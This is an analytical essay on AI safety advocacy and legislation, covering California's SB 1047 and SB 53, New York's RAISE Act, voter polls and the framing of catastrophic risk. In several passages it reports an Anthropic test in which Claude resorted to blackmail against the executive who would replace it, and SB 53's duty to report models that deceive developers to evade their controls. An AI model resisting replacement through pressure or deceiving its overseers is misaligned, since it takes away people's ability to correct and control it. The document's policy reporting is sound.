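Leicht made the most developed case that safety advocates asked for too much too early. In December 2024, he doubted that two years of effort had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He granted that advocates had drawn attention to the issue, but expected smaller accidents to do that anyway.

Leicht argued that the early push had several drawbacks. A rule against a future danger immediately creates paperwork for companies but improves hardly anyone's life in the near term. Lobbyists also ended up with awkward allies. In Europe, they mainly wanted the duties for general-purpose models, but when the AI Act was close to failing, they had to defend all of it alongside a much broader coalition, and they now share the Act's unpopularity. In California, opponents could portray the actors' union, which supported SB 1047, as merely wanting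 to slow AI down. The companies and academics who fought that bill also got to know one another and would organize faster next time. Leicht would have put the effort into building and funding the safety institutes and writing them into law.

He was right that the executive order was fragile and that the institutes would last longer. The incidents of 2026 also support his guess that accidents would bring attention without a campaign. But the EU duties, for which lobbyists took on the most political baggage, are the only binding rules in the table that survived. His alternative was also harder than it sounds, since bills to write the American institute into law passed committees in both the House and the Senate in 2024 but lapsed with the rest.

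The evidence on his warning about a stronger opposition looks mixed so far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their vote. That suggests a larger window than the one in 2023, though people who object to a data center aren't necessarily worried about extinction.

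In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster but not the 67 needed to override the president's veto. He expects more support for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and a duty to secure models against theft. The Center for AI Policy had included whistleblower protections and cybersecurity in its modest plan for 2025.

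Leicht's argument also depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with accidents that reopen the window. Advocates who expected a sudden jump, or who believed 2023 and 2024 were their only chance, had reason to ask for even more than they did. Leicht accepts that people who expect such a jump will find his case less persuasive.

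## The fight over California's SB 1047

Much of Leicht's case against asking for too much too early comes from California's SB 1047. Lobbyists, public campaigners and the AI industry fought over the bill's text in 2024, so it offers a test of whether an ongoing conflict holds attention better than a statement. A bill's hearings, amendments and votes each give reporters another occasion to write, while an open letter makes news for a few days.

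### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three organizations sponsored it, which in California means they helped write and promote it: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI spread widely. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the third group with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, so the bill apparently combined two sets of priorities from its sponsors.

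The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models that a developer had spent more than $10 million adapting. It applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. According to The American Prospect, $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

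Developers of these models would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms";
- keep the ability to shut down models under their control;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- protect employees who reported dangers.

SB 1047 defined critical harms as the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes by an autonomous AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and anything of similar severity. Under the bill, the state attorney general could sue a developer whose model caused such harm or threatened it imminently.

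LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions of the bill. In August, after advice from the industry, Wiener removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that a nine-member board would replace the agency, while an existing department would update the computing thresholds. The final text also replaced an earlier version's standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

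The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine even though amendments had weakened the bill, which fits Leicht's observation that concessions did little to soften its critics.

### Who took sides

The chief executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement took on no obligations by doing so. SB 1047 would have placed legal duties on their companies, and the companies split over it. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement. Meta opposed it too. These companies argued that the state should regulate harmful uses rather than model development, and OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, asked for changes,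 got many of them, and then published a letter that stopped just short of endorsing the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the rival company xAI, endorsed it on 26 August.

The fight also drew in people who had never joined the debate over extinction. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. The American Prospect found no earlier case of her opposing a state bill by a fellow Democrat. More than 120 Hollywood figures signed a letter supporting the bill, though Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed it, noted that some of the actors dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and just disliked AI.

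LexisNexis' *Fight over AI bill in CA, skyrocketing Bitcoin ATM fraud, more* cites a state Senate analysis in which organized opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters three to one. The sponsors, by their own count, had endorsements from more than 100 organizations and companies.

With so many participants, the debate shifted from the danger to the bill itself. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress compared the bill to *The Terminator* and called its premises "science fiction fantasies". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the points that opponents had misstated, including the meaning of perjury, the scope of the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered. People who followed the debate perhaps learned more about startups and open-source software than about why anyone feared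 a catastrophe.

After the veto, the bill's sponsors claimed in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that the bill had brought AI safety "to forefront of a national movement for action". Newsom also acknowledged that it had magnified the conversation about AI's dangers. Neither cited a count of articles as evidence, and no such count seems to exist.

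The available polls show no sign of a lasting national effect. YouGov measured slightly less concern about extinction five months after the veto than one month after Wiener introduced the bill. In August 2024, 42% of likely voters in California said they had recently heard a lot about AI, almost the same share as Pew found among all Americans that month. The two questions differ, and AI may have been in the news everywhere, but Californians do not appear to have been unusually attentive to AI during the bill's busiest weeks.

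### Seven polls on one bill

Both sides commissioned polls to show Newsom that voters agreed with them. Support ranged from 28% to 80%.

| Pollster and client | Dates in 2024 | People surveyed | What respondents read or heard | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and examples of catastrophe, with no objections | 77% | – |
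| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | July | California voters | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Also the changes Anthropic wanted | 65% | – |
| Bold Decision, publicized by the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucrats and departing companies, with no reason for the bill | 28% | 46% |
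| AIPI | Late August | California voters | An opening description like July's | 70% | – |
| YouGov, for a co-sponsor | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Wording absent from the press release | 80% | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Main provisions and arguments, in wording both sides had agreed | 62% | 25% |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording of the Bold Decision question. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new regulatory agency, that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not obey "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question did not mention safety. The Chamber defended the language on penalties by saying it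 came from the bill, but did not address the fact that few small startups could spend $100 million on training one model. Wiener called the survey a push poll about "a made-up bill". Even so, 54% of respondents did not oppose the proposal.

The supporters' first poll had the opposite bias. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described companies testing their most powerful systems for safety and adding reasonable safeguards if a system could shut down the power grid or help someone make biological weapons. It mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% of respondents were in favor. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presents its result as confirmation, but readers can't judge that result without seeing the question.

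AIPI (2024), a think tank that wants regulation to prevent catastrophe, included both sides' arguments in its July poll but described the opponents' case partly as a complaint about "fear mongering". After criticism of its earlier polls, its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Ball. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols and audits, create a state board and allow civil lawsuits. They also read that opponents expected it to concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This is the best single estimate because a supporter and a critic of the bill had agreed on the question before seeing the results.

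The margins of error were about three points for the Bold Decision poll and 3.5 for the joint poll, so chance can account for only a small part of the 34-point gap between them. Most of the gap must come from the wording, which suggests that few voters had a settled opinion of the bill and that most were responding to the description they had just been given.

The polls' results on whether California should act also seemed to conflict, but both could be accurate, since a voter may prefer a national law and still want a state law in its absence. In Bold Decision's poll, 51% thought federal policy would best address safe AI development and 25% preferred state policy. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate.

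Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill in the joint poll. When respondents chose between the two sides' arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. The split narrowed to 48% and 33% when the question named prominent people on each side, including Musk and Hinton for the bill and Pelosi against it.

The examples in the Binder, AIPI and joint poll questions were weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, and none of the questions mentioned extinction or an AI escaping human control. The polls therefore show majority support for safety rules against misuse, but they cannot show whether warnings about extinction or loss of control would have been as popular.

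### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave two main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

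Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Astral Codex Ten dismissed Newsom's veto message as insincere. Scott Alexander pointed out that opponents had worried the bill would cover too many small models, and that nobody wanted it to cover more. A more charitable reading is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI, as the companies did. Alexander replied that this would be useless against a terrorist, who would not comply with California regulations. Newsom's later conduct at least partly supports Alexander's suspicion. A year later, he signed a law that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the vetoed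 bill.

Supporters blamed lobbying for the veto. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, had reportedly hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. The startup investor Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Alexander suspected Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. None of this proves why Newsom vetoed the bill, and Alexander's sources had supported it. But once the bill had passed both chambers, its opponents needed to persuade only Newsom.

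Despite the 62% in the joint poll, Newsom had little reason to fear the voters. AIPI itself admitted when it announced the poll that AI was less salient than other political issues, so public concern and even support for a specific bill were not enough to make a veto politically risky.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill. Alexander compared this to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. It describes these comments and recommends transparency, incident reporting and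 protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. The Senate passed it in May, before the final report, and Assembly amendments then added the duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), 59 Assembly members voted for it, 11 more than for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

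New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
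| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | – | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | – | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

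The surviving provisions mostly require companies to tell the public and the government about their safety plans and about serious incidents. Whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute also survived. The requirement to take reasonable care, the shutdown capability, the annual audit and the supervisory board were dropped.

Catastrophic risk stayed in the text, and in one respect it became more explicit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law names, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026)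 points out that this makes an event reportable before anyone is harmed. An earlier New York text had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York therefore gained earlier warnings when it adopted California's definition, even though Hochul's amendments were a concession.

The California Governor's Office publicized SB 53 in milder terms than the statute uses. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), opened with innovation and public trust, and described a law about mass-casualty risks as a way "to enhance online safety". The opening left out the law's mention of AI that escapes control.

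More states followed in 2026. Illinois enacted a law in July that Anthropic's head of state lobbying called the strongest yet, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Anthropic develops models of the kind these laws cover, so its praise is weak evidence that the law is strict. Massachusetts was debating its own bills that month, and a majority of voters there wanted the state to lead on safety standards without waiting for others. One advocate of stronger rules told GBH that no state bill yet let an official block unsafe behavior. In September, Newsom signed two bills creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

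### A failed message or a first draft?

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt presented SB 1047 as a cautionary tale, arguing that its liability rules surprised academics and startup founders and united them against the bill. Leicht expected those opponents to be stronger next time.

The next fight, over SB 53, came within a year and drew weaker opposition. Chris Lehane of OpenAI again objected to a patchwork of state laws, but Anthropic, which had only come close to endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency* quotes Anthropic crediting "the lessons learned" from the earlier bill. Leicht's warning may still apply to stronger proposals, since SB 53 asked so much less of companies that many had little reason to fight it.

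The warnings are also hard to call a failure, because both houses passed the bill by large majorities and the governor accepted the warnings' premise even though he vetoed it. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and objected to the bill's methods, but it called efforts to promote AI safety critically important (CalChamber, 2024). Supporters did not win consent to enforceable duties.

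The evidence that SB 1047 served as a first draft for later laws is good but incomplete. SB 53 had the same author, two of the same sponsors and the same computing threshold, and it was shaped by a report from a group that Newsom set up because of the veto. New York then copied much of California's text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the California and New York laws nearly identical, though New York's is stricter on fines. But the leading companies had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their safety limits, so legislators could have written a transparency law without SB 1047 as a model.

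The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was not among the new sponsors, was less satisfied. Its newsletter, *AISN 63 California's SB 53 passes the legislature*, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel". SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions but leaves the details of their safety frameworks largely up to them, a much smaller achievement for people who wanted companies to be legally responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

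Nobody can know whether Wiener would have done better to propose SB 53 first. He might have won a transparency law a year earlier without making the same enemies, or the legislature might have watered down the modest bill too. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting up SB 1047 and named three parts he thought could pass on their own: transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and audits. California enacted the first two within a year and a framework for the third within two years.

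## Presenting the risk as national security or present harm

Several of the polls that found majority support for SB 1047 asked about dangers voters already feared, not about extinction. Advocates who reframe the risk this way get a hearing that a warning about extinction might not get, but they give up part of the message.

Presenting catastrophic risk as national security or present harm usually leaves out loss of human control. That danger comes from a country's own AI as much as from an enemy's, and it does not yet have victims whom a politician could name. The framing preserves it if the audience goes on to discuss loss of control and favor measures that would make it less likely. In several cases from 2024 and 2025, the audience discussed it but favored measures that would do little to prevent it.

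### Security arguments and the renamed institutes

Two 2024 documents brought catastrophic risk into national security circles. Gladstone AI's "Action Plan" named weaponization and loss of control as the main dangers, and proposed, on security grounds, legal limits on how much computing power companies may use to train a model. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously, but he used the security argument to justify staying ahead of China, because he thought the United States could solve the problem carefully only with a comfortable lead.

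The security argument can also give a politician who understands the original risk a reason to do nothing. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) recounts an interview with Vice President J. D. Vance, who had recently read a scenario about AI escaping human control. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

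In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Testing for weapons and cyberattacks survived both changes, but loss of control had a weaker position in Washington. The best evidence is a June hearing transcribed in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, testified that the voluntary agreements between companies and the government rested on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and some forms of cyberattack. He asked Congress to fund tests of "further afield" risks too, citing an experiment in which Anthropic's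 model Claude tried to blackmail the executive who was going to replace it.

The new name didn't protect CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from budget cuts either. Representative Jill Tokuda said the agency had faced losing up to 20% of its workforce and more than $325 million. The British institute kept studying loss of control and started to fund outside research on it. In Britain, then, the security label hurt researchers who study bias more than those who study catastrophe.

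### The China hearing of June 2025

Clark and Tokuda spoke at a hearing on 25 June 2025 subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by comparing the competition in AI to the space race and the Cold War. Fourteen members spoke in 100 minutes, and four of them, two from each party, brought up AI turning against people or escaping their control.

Before any witness had spoken, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research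 and write their own rules. Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

The China theme brought Clark and Mark Beall, a cofounder of Gladstone AI, before the committee, but the members learned about loss of control because both men described it plainly. Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. Tokuda cited Beall's testimony that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race to superintelligence, which Beall called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result.

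The theme of competition then shaped members' conclusions. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably frightened many of his colleagues and concluded, "We have got to win." He asked whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark said it had not so far, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, said too much attention to safety "absolutely" could. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue superintelligence with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Beall told Moran that the danger would start when an AI system could build its own successors. Moran agreed, and ended by saying, "We have to win this race."

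The questions least framed as national security or present harm also got the least time. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement, modeled on the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Beall had just begun to discuss superintelligence when Moulton's time ran out. Tokuda asked about loss of control but had no time left for answers, so she requested them in writing. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should need mandatory outside verification, Clark said it was too early because the government and industry first had to agree on the tests.

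The bills followed the same order of priority. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced one that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was still working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AI as capable as people to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to humans. He said nobody should release such a system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe.

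The rivalry with China also served as an argument against regulation. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hold the country back. Beall thought thousands of state bills would slow American companies and that federal guardrails should ideally override them. Clark preferred to keep the states' options open until a federal framework existed.

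Observers disagreed about how much the hearing had achieved. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members showed an understanding that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged that this optimism might be wishful thinking. In *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised several questions but objected that most of the discussion assumed that winning was what mattered. He also criticized Clark, whose company had an interest in seeming patriotic, for understating how serious Anthropic thought the danger was. The transcript supports both accounts. Four of 14 members is a good result for a subject that was not on the program, but the only bill they introduced that day would not make an American model any safer.

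### Children, deepfakes and copyright

Advocates who describe the risk as a present harm appeal to a different fear, one with victims people can picture. Child safety has been the most effective subject. Krishnamoorthi raised it at the China hearing, where he showed a chatbot approving of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents and praised the Illinois legislature for having just passed a ban on therapy chatbots.

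The fullest case for leading with present harms is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and two other organizations. The paper reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers concede that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting mobilization.

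The researchers hope that laws passed in response to such deaths will also guard against catastrophe. A legislature that wants to prevent another suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. The researchers cite environmental policy as a precedent, since it grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They also warn that the process could stall at age limits or symbolic bans.

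The Illinois ban covers one use of chatbots, and a company can comply with it without checking whether its model deceives testers or resists shutdown. California's SB 53 requires companies to report some kinds of deception, but it came out of a fight over catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have documented a law on chatbots and children that later became a law on catastrophic risk.

Deepfakes have the same limitation. They topped YouGov's 2026 list of worries about AI, far ahead of extinction, so people will listen to an advocate who raises them. But a law against sexual deepfakes governs what people make and share, and it could succeed completely while the most advanced systems became harder to control. Discussion of deepfakes was also easy to divert. When André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked at the China hearing about deepfakes and public opinion, Mahnken talked about the Chinese Communist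 Party's long history of propaganda. LaHood later listed rules on deepfakes among the state laws that might slow the country down.

Copyright looked promising for pause campaigners because artists were already angry at AI companies. In a 2025 online discussion, a campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI's global organization said they had expected artists who joined over copyright to eventually worry about extinction too. The campaigner compared them to people who become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral argument about animals.

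Recruiting artists was harder than expected. The organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but this produced no recruits. Several media campaigns on copyright drew little attention. The campaigner could not explain why, and concluded that extinction should be at the center of everything PauseAI does. In the campaigner's view, PauseAI could still protest about current events, such as Google DeepMind's failure to keep promises it made in Seoul, as long as its signs and speeches explained that the promises mattered because of extinction.

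This is one person's recollection, and there is no figure for how many people an extinction message would have recruited from the same group. Facebook group members also ignore most of what organizers post. The account is still useful because the campaigner initially favored translation and tried it. PauseAI's American branch still recruits people on any grounds.

### What message tests measure

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times. A message scores zero if people pick it as most likely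 and least likely equally often.

| Theme | Average result | Who responded best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Highest | People over 65 |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | People over 65, and women more than men |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Two messages averaged zero and a third did much worse | People aged 35 to 44 |
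| Inequality | Weak | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The result for weapons gives some support to advocates who use the national security argument with conservatives. The low score for existential risk is harder to interpret, because some theme has to finish last in a forced choice and the test had no control group that saw no message. The test shows that the extinction messages were less appealing than the others, but not whether they would have persuaded anyone if shown alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could greatly change a theme's average. The worst mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered that theme's average.

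The researchers' own surveys complicate the case for messages about jobs. In June 2025, they polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI was also around 60% in the polls they cite, so people were about as worried about it as about the themes that beat it in the message test. Loss of control falls behind only when people must choose between worries, which is closer to a measure of salience. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme that wins a message test may therefore not lead people to contact a legislator.

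The paper attributes the weakness of extinction messages to psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no experiments showing that it applies to AI. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, extinction messages might do better once AI has caused a disaster that people remember.

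### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracted people from bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

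The online survey showed people only a few headlines and did not measure competition for newspaper space or a legislator's time. A researcher in AI governance looked for that kind of competition in late 2023, using Google searches since January 2022. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 62nd percentile to the 50th. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of interest, and the researcher called them weak evidence.

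Funding and policy also showed little sign that concern about existential risk was crowding out present harms. In August 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The Bletchley summit is the best counterexample, because three of its four roundtables on risk were about existential dangers. The British government argued that existing bodies could deal with the other harms.

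These findings weaken one reason for avoiding extinction warnings, but they don't show that talking about present harms makes people more likely to worry about extinction. Testing that would require showing some people a message about chatbots and children, then asking them weeks later about losing control of AI. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Plain warnings and competing frames

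MIRI objects to translation because it thinks the public already hears too many incompatible stories about AI. In 2026, Howe, who writes for its communications team, described news coverage that presents AI as about to take every job in one article and as a useless scam in the next. In some articles, AI could never be dangerous because it does only what people ask, and in others it will be dangerous for the same reason. He doubts that a reader without contacts in the field could form a useful picture of AI from this coverage.

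His evidence comes from about 3,400 articles, videos and other items his team collected over six months. Anthropic's Claude identified up to four unstated assumptions in each item and grouped the assumptions every week. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April, items that assumed an extinction risk became modestly more common, but they were soon far outnumbered by items that treated such fears as dangerous scaremongering or as hype to raise company valuations. Reports in late February that the US military had used Claude in its assault on Iran brought a spike in items about AI as the key to winning wars.

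Howe calls the method crude and warns readers not to rely heavily on his charts. They show the assumptions in articles, and he has no data on what readers conclude. If he is right about the news, though, an advocate who presents the risk as national security or present harm adds one more story to the confusion and has little control over which story an event will support. His remedy is a MIRI news site called AI StopWatch, which covers AI from a single point of view and is billed as "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". He is still happy to help people who want to stop the race for other reasons.

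Soares goes further, arguing that translation can damage the advocate's credibility. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were "much bigger than that", and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

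Soares reads the history of SB 1047 the same way. Friends of his helped draft the bill, and he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and that a bill asking for annual reports looked "fishy" coming from people who thought everyone might die. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

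For evidence that could distinguish them, Soares turned to his book with Yudkowsky. MIRI asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Their praise matters because advocates most often reframe the risk for this audience, and the book stated it directly. But the sample is tiny, and people who agree to read a book about extinction are already more open to the idea than most. Soares also reports that famous strangers rarely replied and that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but not in public, so officials may worry about extinction and still think it risky to say so.

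Trippenbach and colleagues tested which short messages would move ordinary Americans to act, while Soares asked influential people to read a whole book, so both could be right about their own audience. Soares objects when people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone talk only about terrorists with bioweapons. He accepts cooperation on smaller measures, and would have advocates tell a senator what they believe, offer to explain it, and then work with the senator wherever their interests overlap.

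The friend who helped draft SB 1047 later advised Soares on which endorsements would impress Washington, and admitted that the endorsements had changed his sense of what people there would accept. But he still wasn't sure a blunter bill would have done better, because plain speaking that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. By 2025, a Republican congressman could ask about an AI that had tried to blackmail someone in an experiment. Advocates had no such experiment to point to when SB 1047 was being drafted.

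## What brought attention back in 2025

The blackmail experiment that a Republican congressman asked about in June 2025 was one of the events that put the dangers of AI back in the news. Safety organizations arranged some of these events, while others came from AI companies, governments, or deaths and accidents. The table sorts the main events of 2025 and 2026 by source.

| Date | Event | Who made it happen | Was catastrophic risk part of it? |
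| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | AI company | No |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris | Governments | Barely |
| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario about superintelligence | Advocates | Yes |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test | AI company | Yes |
| 22 May 2025 | The House passes a moratorium on state AI laws | Governments | No |
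| 25 June 2025 | House hearing on AI and China | Governments | Yes, for four of 14 members |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium | Governments | Hardly |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI | Nobody's plan | No |
| 16 September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Advocates | Yes |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Governments | Yes |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Advocates | Yes |
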